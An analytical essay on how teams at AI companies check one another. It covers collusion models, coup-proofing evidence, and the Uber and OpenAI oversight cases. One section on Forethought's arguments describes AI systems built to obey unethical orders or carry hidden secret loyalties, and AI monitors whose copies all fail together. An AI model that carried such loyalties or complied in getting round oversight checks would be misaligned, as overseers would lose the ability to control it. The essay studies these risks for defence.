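In a circle of four, a team can't directly return the favour of silence. Security stays silent about infrastructure, but legal is the team that watches security, so each team benefits only if all four stay silent. Retaliation is also indirect. If legal reports security, security has no lapse of legal's to report and can only report infrastructure, which then reports safety, which then reports legal. If each step takes a week, legal gains 6 a week for three weeks before it starts to lose. Staying silent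 is then the better choice only if the weekly chance that the arrangement continues is above about 84 percent.

This helps little if staff stay in their posts for long. If they stay for about a year on average, the weekly chance is 98 percent, and teams do better by staying silent in both the pair and the circle of four. A circle would then need 27 teams before a team did better by breaking the silence, and long circles make it harder to identify a dishonest team. Teams can also trade favours other than silence. Infrastructure might move security's jobs to the front of the computing queue, which lets the two deal directly even in a circle.

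A larger circle is also more likely to include a team that reports lapses whatever the others do. As in the earlier checking game, one such team gives all the others a reason to do their jobs.

### Watchers who stop looking

The security team might also agree not to monitor at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport a finding from a payment in advance to stop monitoring. In its model, the principal can ignore advance payments if supervision is likely enough to produce information with little effort. Checking logs for a rare theft may not meet that condition, because it takes hours and usually turns up nothing.

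Outsiders can't easily tell whether a team has been bribed to overlook problems or has just become lazy. Planting problems for the team to find would expose either failure, unless someone warned the team. But a team can become lazy without anyone else's involvement, and adding more overseers can encourage this.

Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear plants could make the plants less secure. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to add guards and patrols. His three reasons for caution also apply to teams of employees.

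One is that guards rely on one another, which he called social shirking. Suppose a guard working alone notices 90 percent of intruders. Two equally alert guards working independently would together notice 99 percent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and notices only 60 percent, together they notice 84 percent, fewer than the one guard did alone.

Extra protection can also lead people to overcompensate by taking more risks. The head of an AI company who knows that two teams review every copy of the weights might allow more copies. If the reviews halve the chance that each copy leaks, but the company makes three times as many copies, the expected number of leaks rises by half.

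Sagan's remaining reason is common-mode error, in which the guards fail together. This could happen if one guard helped the intruders and was able to disable the others' alarms. If one guard in a thousand would do this, a force of 10 has about a 1 percent chance of including one, and a force of 100 has nearly a 10 percent chance. The four teams at an AI company could also fail together for other reasons, including pressure from a shared superior.

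Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested these ideas by adding guards to a simple simulated security system. Common-mode error made the system less secure as the number of guards grew. Social shirking wasted effort and made common-mode error worse, but overcompensation did not cause extra guards to reduce security. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how often real guards behave this way. Sagan accepted that his argument is a reason to think carefully about the number of guards and does not show that adding them has no benefit.

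His argument counts against the advice to have several of the four teams test each one so that they can identify a liar. In the simplest circle, each team has only one checker, who can't assume that someone else will do the job, but if three teams check security, each can assume that the others will do it.

### How often fraud involves several people

No public count exists of collusion between teams at AI companies, but investigators have collected figures on fraud by employees in general. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest Report to the Nations from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases:

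| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Nearly half of ACFE's fraud cases involved at least two people. The most common accomplices were other employees (48 percent), followed by vendors (29 percent). ACFE suggests that losses are higher when people collude partly because they can get round controls more easily, but a large fraud may also need more people. The figures don't distinguish between a watcher who colluded with the person being checked and two clerks who stole together, so they can't show how often the kind of collusion in Tirole's model occurs.

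The sample isn't random either. ACFE ran an online survey of certified fraud examiners from July to September 2025 and asked each to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Asking for the largest case probably raises the reported losses, and perhaps also the share of cases with several perpetrators. The sample also excludes collusion that nobody discovered.

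### Remedies and their costs

The survey also compares organisations that had a given control at the time of the fraud with those that didn't:

| Control | Share of cases with it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 |

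These differences don't prove that the controls prevented losses. Organisations that rotate staff may be better run in other ways. A control that catches many small frauds would also lower the median loss, even if it prevented none of the large ones.

**Rotation** makes traded silence less valuable because the teams' staff expect to face each other for less time. With the earlier numbers, though, reporting becomes the better choice only if a pairing lasts less than two and a half weeks on average, or less than about six and a half weeks in an arrangement of four teams. No company could train people that quickly. Rotation helps more by letting a newcomer see what the last person was hiding. ACFE lists refusing to take holidays as a warning sign of fraud, and the median loss was $250,000 in cases where the fraudster had refused. A company could get some of this benefit by making each reviewer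 take two weeks off a year while someone else does the reviews.

Rotating reviewers gives more people access to the logs and leaves less experienced people reading them. If four people review the logs and the company replaces all of them every year, twenty people will have had access after five years. New reviewers are also more likely to miss an unusual login because they don't yet know what normal activity looks like.

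Rewards for findings counter the bribe in Tirole's model, but the company must also offer them to people who would have reported the breach anyway. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) weighs this expense against the deterrence lost when dishonest auditors take bribes. If nearly all auditors are honest, rewarding all of them may cost more than it saves.

The rewards could also be very large. If stolen weights would sell for $10 million, a single watching team would need a reward above that, and two teams would need more than $5 million each. The company could halve the total by paying only the first team to report, since the thief would still have to offer each team as much as it could earn by reporting her. But if the two teams trusted each other, they could agree to split her bribe rather than race for one reward. Large rewards also give teams a reason to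 exaggerate minor lapses, or to let a small breach grow before they report it. And engineers may stop admitting honest mistakes to a colleague who earns money by reporting them.

Overlapping checks mean that a thief must bribe more people, but they take more staff time, give more people access to sensitive records and encourage each checker to rely on the others. They also fail if the checkers collude. *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure*, a dissertation, finds that when employees can collude fairly easily, introducing internal controls can leave the employer and employees collectively worse off, even if output rises.

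A company can reduce the shirking by having a second team repeat only a random sample of the checks, chosen after the first team has signed its report. The security team then can't leave a particular log for the safety team to read, because the safety team will never see most logs. The second team should also work without seeing the first team's conclusions, or it may just copy them.

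## How a shared superior can align every team

Four teams can also fail together even if none of them has taken a bribe or grown lazy. They all answer to the chief executive, and they can check one another without any of them checking him.

Suppose the teams' shared superior wants a private copy of an unreleased model so that no one can see what he asks it to do. Under the division of work described earlier, he needs the infrastructure team to copy the weights, the security and safety teams to approve, and the legal team to find nothing wrong afterwards, and he has power over all of these teams.

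### The superior's powers

The shared superior's simplest method is to give orders. He can tell infrastructure that a government customer needs a copy, tell security and safety to approve it, and tell legal that the customer's name is confidential. None of these orders sounds criminal, and each team hears only its own. The log will contain every approval the rules require, but it will not show that the stated reason was false.

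A shared superior needs to give fewer orders if he chose the heads of the teams himself, since people who owe him their careers may guess what he wants. South Korea is a recent example on a national scale. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, describes how President Yoon Suk Yeol gave former pupils of his high school key posts in the military, the prosecutor's office, the police and the intelligence service, which were formally separate organisations. In December 2024 he declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to shut down parliament.

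People have a reason to go along with a superior who controls their pay and promotions. A retired general who helped plan the South Korean operation reportedly recruited serving officers through his personal connections and his influence over their promotions. A chief executive can use bonuses in the same way. He can also weaken a whole team by cutting its budget, and present the cut as a way to save money. If a team needs six people to read all the logs, cutting it to two leaves two thirds of the entries unread.

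A shared superior can remove a check by reorganising the company, without anyone refusing to carry it out. If he puts infrastructure and security under a single head of operations, security is then checking colleagues who have the same boss. If he dissolves the safety team and gives its tests to the researchers who build the models, nobody checks legal any more, and people who want the model to succeed now approve access to the weights. Companies also reorganise for good reasons, so employees may not notice that a check is gone.

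A shared superior can also limit what each team knows. He can use the rule of least privilege as an excuse to declare a project secret and keep its jobs out of the record that the infrastructure team checks. Forethought adds that he could demand to use the strongest models without monitoring, arguing that this reduces the company's legal liability, and could direct extra computing power to his own projects.

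If a team objects anyway, the dispute goes to the shared superior. He can rule that the copy was legitimate, which gives the other teams a written decision to rely on. He can also dismiss the team head who objected.

A company can't simply abolish these powers, because even an honest chief executive needs most of them to run it, but it could give some of them to a board committee. Outsiders can also see some of the powers being used more easily than others. Dismissing someone or merging two teams prompts questions, while an order over the telephone may leave no trace. But outsiders who notice may still be unable to act. Starting in July 2024, five months before Yoon declared martial law, South Korean opposition lawmakers challenged his choices for defence minister and important commands, and speculated that he was preparing to declare it.

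### Why more teams don't solve the problem

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared superior matters. Suppose each of the four teams has a 0.1 probability of tolerating a given breach, and each decides independently. The probability that all four would tolerate it is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

Suppose that the chief executive is the wrongdoer in 2 percent of cases, and that in half of those he can make every team comply. That alone lets a breach through in 1 percent of all cases (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01). The total is slightly higher, because the teams can still fail independently in the other 99 percent.

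| Number of teams | All tolerate the breach, deciding independently | All tolerate it, with a superior who can align them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 1.00% |

Adding a second team greatly lowers the risk in both columns. But going from four teams to eight lowers the risk in the last column by only about one case in 10,000, and no number of teams can bring it below 1 percent. Halving the chief executive's chance of aligning the teams would lower that risk to about half a percent. Sagan's corrupt guard who disables the other guards' alarms presents the same problem, except that here the common cause of failure is the person in charge.

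Nobody knows how often a chief executive would be the wrongdoer, and 2 percent may be far too high, but the conclusion holds even if the rate is much lower. If he were the wrongdoer in one case in 1,000 and could align the teams half the time, he would let a breach through once in 2,000 cases, five times as often as four independent teams would fail by themselves.

### Evidence from rival armies

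Rulers have a similar worry about soldiers, who control weapons that the ruler can't operate alone. Many have responded with counterbalancing, which means keeping rival armed forces, such as presidential guards, militarised police or militias, so that none can seize power by itself. The political scientist Erica De Bruin told Hamilton College in 2020 that the crucial feature is that these forces report to the government outside the army's chain of command. The ruler hopes that they will stop a coup.

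De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested whether rulers can prevent coups by counterbalancing the military with other security forces. She compared security forces across countries and over time, and added sixteen case studies. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, but these rulers did not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

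De Bruin developed the research in a 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), an interview with her, the book covers 110 countries over fifty years and draws on more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and coup participants' memoirs. She included rulers who fell as well as those who survived. Many earlier studies had concentrated on rulers who kept rival forces and stayed in power, which makes it hard to tell whether the rival forces were the reason they survived.

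Rival forces might stop a coup in two ways. Their commanders seldom meet, so plotters may find it hard to win them over in advance. Or a rival force may fight because it expects the new rulers to disband it or reduce its status. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that De Bruin looked for both in sixteen coup attempts, of which twelve failed, and found that the fear of being disbanded or losing status mattered much more. For a company, this suggests that keeping the heads of the teams apart would achieve little by itself, and that a team also needs something to lose if the breach succeeds.

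The book also describes the drawbacks of creating a new force, which can anger soldiers who see it as a threat to their position. De Bruin found that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. She acknowledges that she can't rule out that rulers who already expect a coup are more likely to create a new force. She also found that an armed rival makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. For example, she compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into war.

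A company that gives a new team power over its security staff should expect some resentment, probably in the form of withheld information. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, a 2025 article on how dictators create rival forces without provoking the army, starts from earlier findings that timing is essential. A company might likewise meet less resistance just after a security incident, when few people would argue that the old arrangement had worked.

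Other researchers disagree about what counterbalancing achieves. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, argued that dividing the military lowers the risk of a coup until there are about two equally strong forces, after which further division may raise it again. Their data for 1975 to 1999 strongly supported this for coup attempts but not for their success. De Bruin, by contrast, found that counterbalancing affected whether coups succeeded but did not reduce attempts. Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg, who reviewed her book, wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He wanted to see whether her result on coup success would hold with other measures of counterbalancing. This divided evidence gives only modest support to the idea that rival organisations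 restrain each other, and none to the idea that more rivals are always better.

The studies are also about a different problem from that of a dishonest chief executive. Rulers created rival forces to protect themselves from their subordinates, and De Bruin's book covers traditional military coups rather than illegal power grabs by the ruler. If the analogy holds, it supports using a circle of teams to protect the chief executive and the company from a corrupt administrator or head of department.

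Like armies, company teams get their orders, pay and promotions from above and control something their superior can't easily use without them. But a presidential guard can shoot at the plotters, while a legal team can only refuse, suspend access or tell someone. A coup is also public and over quickly, whereas the theft of a model can stay secret for years. Most importantly, a guard that defeats a coup can expect the ruler's gratitude, but a team that resists its own chief executive can expect resentment. The motive De Bruin found in rival forces would therefore encourage the team to side with the chief executive.

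### When the ruler is the plotter

In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office illegally attacks a parliament, a court or an election to keep or extend his power. Writing in Asia Times, John Chin and Joe Wright count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including failed attempts. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. We would expect such a gap if subordinates find it harder to resist the person they work for than to resist a rival. The gap doesn't measure how much easier a self-coup is, though, because leaders presumably try only when they expect to win.

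Yoon's attempt on 3 December 2024 was one of the failures. GIGA reports that plans for martial law existed as early as March, and that commanders met secretly with the defence minister, and sometimes with Yoon, that year. As president, Yoon was able to mobilise the police and four military commands, even though each command had its own commander. The four were responsible for defending the capital, counterintelligence, military intelligence and special forces.

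Some soldiers refused their orders or deliberately stalled, but significant parts of the deployed units obeyed. Troops were late reaching parliament, which gave lawmakers time to enter the building, and civilians physically kept soldiers out of the main hall. All 190 lawmakers present, 18 of them from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law, and he lifted it six hours after declaring it.

Accounts differ on what saved the parliament. GIGA credits swift resistance from the opposition and the public, and thinks a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* credits the military's self-restraint. Chin and Wright say that most self-coups fail when military and party leaders desert the person who started them, and that crowds in the streets can make soldiers more likely to do so. These explanations are compatible, but a company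 could count only on its employees refusing to take part, because the public wouldn't know that someone was secretly copying model weights and so couldn't gather to stop it.

When investigators first tried to arrest Yoon, the Presidential Security Service, a force created to protect the president, stopped them. The investigators arrested him in January 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, as Koo reports in *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection in Martial Law Trial*. It also gave his defence minister 30 years and two former police chiefs 12 and 10. Five former military commanders received between nine and 18 years in September, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Future commanders will know that obeying such an order can end in prison,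 which gives them a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on their conscience. An employee asked to help a chief executive steal a model would have the same reason to refuse only if she expected somebody outside his control to find out.

### How many people he has to persuade

The calculation above uses a fixed number for the chief executive's chance of aligning the teams, but splitting the work among more teams may lower that chance. Suppose he has to persuade one person in each of the four teams, and each agrees with probability 0.84, regardless of what the others do. All four will agree in about half of his attempts, which gives the same 1 in 100 as before. If one team did all the work, he would have to persuade only one person and would succeed 84 percent of the time. With eight teams, he would succeed about 25 percent of the time.

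Adding teams helps against a dishonest superior if their members decide independently, but not if they all have the same reason to give in, such as shares in the company or a belief that everyone else has already agreed. Real teams are probably somewhere in between.

His power to dismiss people undoes much of the benefit. Suppose he can replace one person who refuses in each team, and the successor is as likely to agree as the first person. His chance of getting all four teams to comply rises from about 50 percent to 90 percent. Doubling the number of teams would lower it only to 81 percent, so protecting the four existing team heads from dismissal would help more than adding four teams. In practice, he would also choose successors who were more likely to agree.

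People who refuse to help a chief executive can expose his plan as well as delay it, because they now know what he wanted. Those who agree could also expose it. If each accomplice has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plan in a given year, the risk with four accomplices is 19 percent. If each of the four needs help from two colleagues, there are twelve accomplices and the risk is 46 percent. A chief executive who works this out may decide not to start.

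All of this assumes the shared superior needs the four teams. If a single administrator can copy the weights without prior approval, he has to persuade only her, then hope the others overlook the copy or accept his explanation. The number of people he must persuade therefore depends more on the access system than on the organisation chart. A lock that opens only with approval from both security and safety forces him to approach both teams. He can avoid this if he can order an administrator to remove the lock, so changing it should require the same approvals as opening it.

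### Replacing the people who might refuse

Forethought argues that advanced AI could end this kind of resistance. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and some balk at orders they consider wrong. AI systems that can do these jobs and obey one person would remove the need to persuade anyone. A leader could demand this obedience openly, so the argument doesn't require the systems to have hidden loyalties.

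In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. The system will therefore follow unethical instructions if they are legal, which could include an instruction to plant a secret loyalty in the next generation of models. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer employees need access to the strongest models, until perhaps only senior leaders have it.

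The company may still have four teams on paper, but their decisions are no longer independent if it uses copies of one AI model to approve access, read the logs and review the approvals. If that model would comply with the chief executive's request 84 percent of the time, and all its copies respond alike, all four checks fail together 84 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if the decisions were independent. If the company has trained the model to obey him, the checks nearly always fail. There is also no human accomplice who might later have second thoughts.

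Forethought recommends a number of safeguards against this, several of which resemble mutual oversight:

- Train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone evade the company's security or plant a secret loyalty. Have several independent groups test whether they do refuse.
- Log how employees use AI inside the company, and review the logs for attempts at tampering.
- Divide the development of models among teams. Even when AI can do all the work, keep different human teams in charge of different stages.
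- Have several people review all the code that goes into making a model.
- Calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training, store it in several safe places, and check regularly that it still matches.
- Ask a team of testers to try, under realistic conditions, to reach a model without safeguards or to plant a secret loyalty.
- Set up AI systems to alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup.

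An AI reviewer that refuses improper orders could be better than a human one in some respects, because it doesn't depend on the company for a salary or promotion. But the chief executive could order staff to retrain it until it complied. Whether it protects anyone therefore depends on who controls its training, which is why dividing control among human teams matters so much. The fingerprint would help expose secret retraining, provided that someone other than the chief executive holds a copy and keeps checking the reviewer against it.

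Forethought acknowledges that many of these measures could slow the work or create legal risks, and that a leader could cite the lost productivity as a reason to remove them. It therefore wants more research into versions with fewer of these drawbacks. Some arrangements would be harder for one person to cancel, such as contract terms agreed between a government and a company, or a right to information that other powerful people would fight to keep.

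Forethought's other reason for optimism is that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act if they had the chance but would not work for years to create one. If so, even safeguards that a determined chief executive could remove would lower the 2 percent in the earlier calculation, because fewer chief executives would try.

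## Cross-checks between teams at Uber and OpenAI

Companies rarely publish what happens when one of their teams catches another doing something wrong. Outsiders know about such disputes at OpenAI and the ride-hailing company Uber from a criminal trial, a civil lawsuit, three dismissals and employees who talked to newspapers. The evidence ranges from a jury's verdict to anonymous complaints, and most of it concerns checks that failed.

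### Uber's concealed breach

In November 2016, hackers emailed Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, to say they had found a way into the company's data. They had copied records of about 57 million passengers and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. An earlier breach had already led the FTC to investigate Uber's data security, and Sullivan had testified to the commission under oath ten days before the email.

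According to the US Justice Department's account of the trial evidence, Sullivan told a subordinate that they couldn't let the news get out, and that people outside the security team were to be told there was no investigation. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws in its software. In return, the hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

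Craig Clark, a lawyer, worked with the security team on its response. When Uber later dismissed him, press reports said he reported to Sullivan, the security chief, who was also a deputy general counsel. The lawyer best placed to check Sullivan therefore worked for him. Uber's general counsel and the lawyers handling the FTC inquiry were more independent and so in a better position to object, but the Justice Department says Sullivan kept working with them without mentioning the breach.

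Sullivan reported to the chief executive, Travis Kalanick. In messages that prosecutors made public, Kalanick discussed treating the payment as a bug bounty and wanted the matter documented tightly. The messages are good evidence that he knew about the hackers and the plan to pay them, but much weaker evidence that he knew what Sullivan was keeping from the FTC. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick.

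Kalanick resigned in June 2017, and his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked about the incident that autumn. The Justice Department says Sullivan misled him about when Uber had paid the hackers and edited a summary to remove the fact that they had taken a large amount of personal data. Sullivan also misled the outside lawyers Uber had hired to investigate. The new management still found out what had happened, told the FTC and the public in November 2017, and fired both Sullivan and Clark.

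At Sullivan's trial, Clark testified under immunity. The defence argued that the company's lawyers were responsible for deciding whom to tell about the hack. In October 2022 the jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's inquiry and of concealing a felony, and the judge later sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, rejecting the argument that the confidentiality agreements had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact.

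Uber could easily have closed the gap by having Clark report to the general counsel and by automatically notifying her office of any large payment to a hacker. Neither step would have restrained a chief executive who wanted to keep the matter secret. The concealment ended only after Uber replaced its chief executive with someone who had no part in the original decision.

### A safety review at OpenAI

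Direct contact between departments worked better in an episode that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described under oath. Lawyers played her recorded deposition on 6 May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to her testimony, chief executive Sam Altman told her that the legal department had decided a new GPT model didn't need to go to the deployment safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes this board as an internal body that reviewed new models before release. Murati answered "No" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

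Mira Murati checked a statement by Sam Altman with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel. She found that the two men's accounts differed and, to be safe, made sure the model went through the board, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026). Murati and Kwon both worked under Altman, so each could have taken his word for what the other's department thought.

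Altman defended his honesty in general terms in his testimony on 12 May. Musk's lawyers had cited testimony against him from Murati and other former colleagues, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports, and he replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) adds that he admitted to an occasional lie. When a lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he said "I do not think so" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). None of these reports includes an answer from him about the safety board.

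Murati's testimony deserves some weight because she gave it under oath and wasn't simply an opponent of Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023, when the board briefly removed him. But she now runs a rival company, and her account gives only one side of the conversation with Kwon. Two differing accounts could also come from a misunderstanding, so the conversation alone doesn't show that Altman meant to deceive her.

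The check needed no investigation or new staff. Murati asked the department that had supposedly granted the exemption, and it did not confirm having done so. But she asked on her own initiative, and she had a reason to be suspicious. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. An executive who trusted him more, or was busier, might have let the model skip the review.

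A company can make the same check routine by having its legal team send exemption decisions directly to the safety board. The board would review every model unless it had a written exemption from legal. A chief executive could still press the lawyers to sign, but he couldn't claim an opinion they had never given.

Press accounts describe similar gaps between what Altman told people and what the responsible body had decided. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from journalist Keach Hagey's book, says that in winter 2022 he told OpenAI's directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

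thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes two more examples from The New Yorker. In one, Altman briefed the directors for hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. Another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it because an employee pulled her aside as she left. In the other, Altman assured an internal meeting that safety teams had been "looped in" on his plan for an enormous chip venture. Jan Leike, who helped lead one of those teams, wrote to urge him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it.

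These accounts rest on insiders' recollections rather than sworn testimony, and people who had fallen out with Altman may remember events unkindly. But like Murati's account, they suggest that a shared superior who carries messages between teams can change them, and that the teams find out only if they also talk to each other.

### The investigation of three safety researchers

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team investigated three members of the company's safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on keeping AI systems under human control and wanted models to keep writing out their reasoning in a form people can read. Researchers rely on this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, to notice when a model is planning something it shouldn't.

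On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company began looking for the source of the leak, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Mint republished. Security staff called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

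Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, of passing the information on. They found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in interviews and statements. OpenAI replied on 9 October with a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express reproduces, and its spokeswoman later answered the Journal's questions.

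| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for dismissal | They broke "clear policies" on sensitive information, and the breach of trust went beyond what their letter describes | They never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled |
| The leak | It suspected them of giving an outside researcher details of its model designs | They shared no confidential information with anyone outside, and the article harmed their own campaign |
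| Signal | It had not approved the app, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice, and OpenAI's leaders cited them as a reason |
| Korbak's contacts | Korbak says it told him that he had used "unsanctioned channels" | He was OpenAI's technical contact for an outside inquiry, and the company was still writing the rules |
| Balesni's contacts | Its public note gives no separate explanation | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt, kept his managers informed and removed company secrets |
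| Wang's access to an executive's email | It had no problem with the access itself | She had asked IT to remove the access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |
| Safety concerns | It has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns | Former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts |

The outside inquiry concerned the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine what the company's agents had done, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak therefore had a work reason to talk to Greenblatt, whom security came to suspect. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

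OpenAI gave Wang access to the executive's inbox so she could help with recruiting. She says that her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own and that she couldn't remove the account herself. The three also mention a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they couldn't respond.

Investigating a leak of model designs is part of a security team's job, and safety researchers shouldn't be exempt, because someone in the circle of four teams has to check what they do with sensitive access. But these three had made demands that were inconvenient for the company. Korbak had complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, Balesni was campaigning for limits on less readable designs, and Wang had signed a letter calling for slower AI development. Most of the published facts would fit either a proper leak inquiry or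 an excuse to remove critics.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask how security chose whom to check. Suppose 100 employees knew the leaked design, and 20 of them had criticised it. If security picked three people at random, the chance that all three were critics would be under 1 percent. If it instead had good reason to check only the eight employees in touch with Greenblatt, and six of them were critics, the chance would be about 36 percent, which would hardly be suspicious. People who campaign for outside oversight naturally talk to more outsiders, so the number of critics under investigation means little without a list of everyone security considered.

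The date and wording of the rules also matter. OpenAI refers to clear policies, while the researchers say the company made up its procedures for the METR inquiry as it went along. A written rule from before the conversations would support OpenAI, especially if the company had enforced it against other employees who used Signal. Evidence that managers routinely used disappearing messages without consequences would support the researchers.

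OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. This protects employees as well as the company, but it prevents outsiders from judging the case. Someone independent could read the file in confidence. Under the earlier division of work, that would be the legal team, which reviews security's investigations, but here the company's leaders had already endorsed the result. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among other bodies. A board committee like that would be a better reviewer than a department under the chief executive. It would need the power to reinstate people and would need to hear from the accused before deciding.

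Another OpenAI case shows a more independent process. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), also published by The Indian Express, reports that the company found a recording device in an executive conference room. In October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with installing it. These are only allegations, but they are specific, and a court outside the company will hear his defence. Most breaches of company policy aren't crimes, so an employee accused of such a breach gets a fair hearing only if the company provides one.

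Messaging rules also affect dissent more widely. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent fellow directors his evidence against Altman as disappearing messages, which thezvi attributes to fear of Altman. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but they can also protect someone who reports a superior. A company that bans them should provide a confidential channel that the superior can't read, or the ban will also weaken a check on that superior.

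In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), an advocate for AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. This is a fair inference about OpenAI's process, because employees have to trust an investigation that nobody outside the company can examine. However, the public evidence doesn't settle what OpenAI's motives were.

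### Warnings and reorganisations

Employees can also see and report a problem without the power to stop the work. In The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026), two employees describe emailing top executives months before the Hugging Face hack. They worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no new protections followed.

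The newspaper saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than the employees' recollections alone. It doesn't identify the employees' team, so this may have been employees warning their superiors rather than one department checking another. The monitoring they wanted also might not have prevented the hack.

Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved. According to DT Next's reprint of the article, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took any security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster".

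Some of those outside researchers remember a slower response. The Chinese news site IT之家's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, summarising the same investigation, describes two examples:

- In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way to read all its employees' conversations on the messaging service Slack. OpenAI first objected to how the firm had tested its systems. Stuckey later apologised, and the company paid $6,500.
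- In September, the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose users' private chats on a compromised device. The report went nowhere until its analyst Patrick Wardle contacted Stuckey and other OpenAI employees he knew. Engineers then fixed the flaw, and OpenAI paid $500.

For both Wardle and Murati, the official route failed and a personal contact succeeded, so their experiences are reassuring only for people who already know whom to call.

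Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states, and that its recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job".

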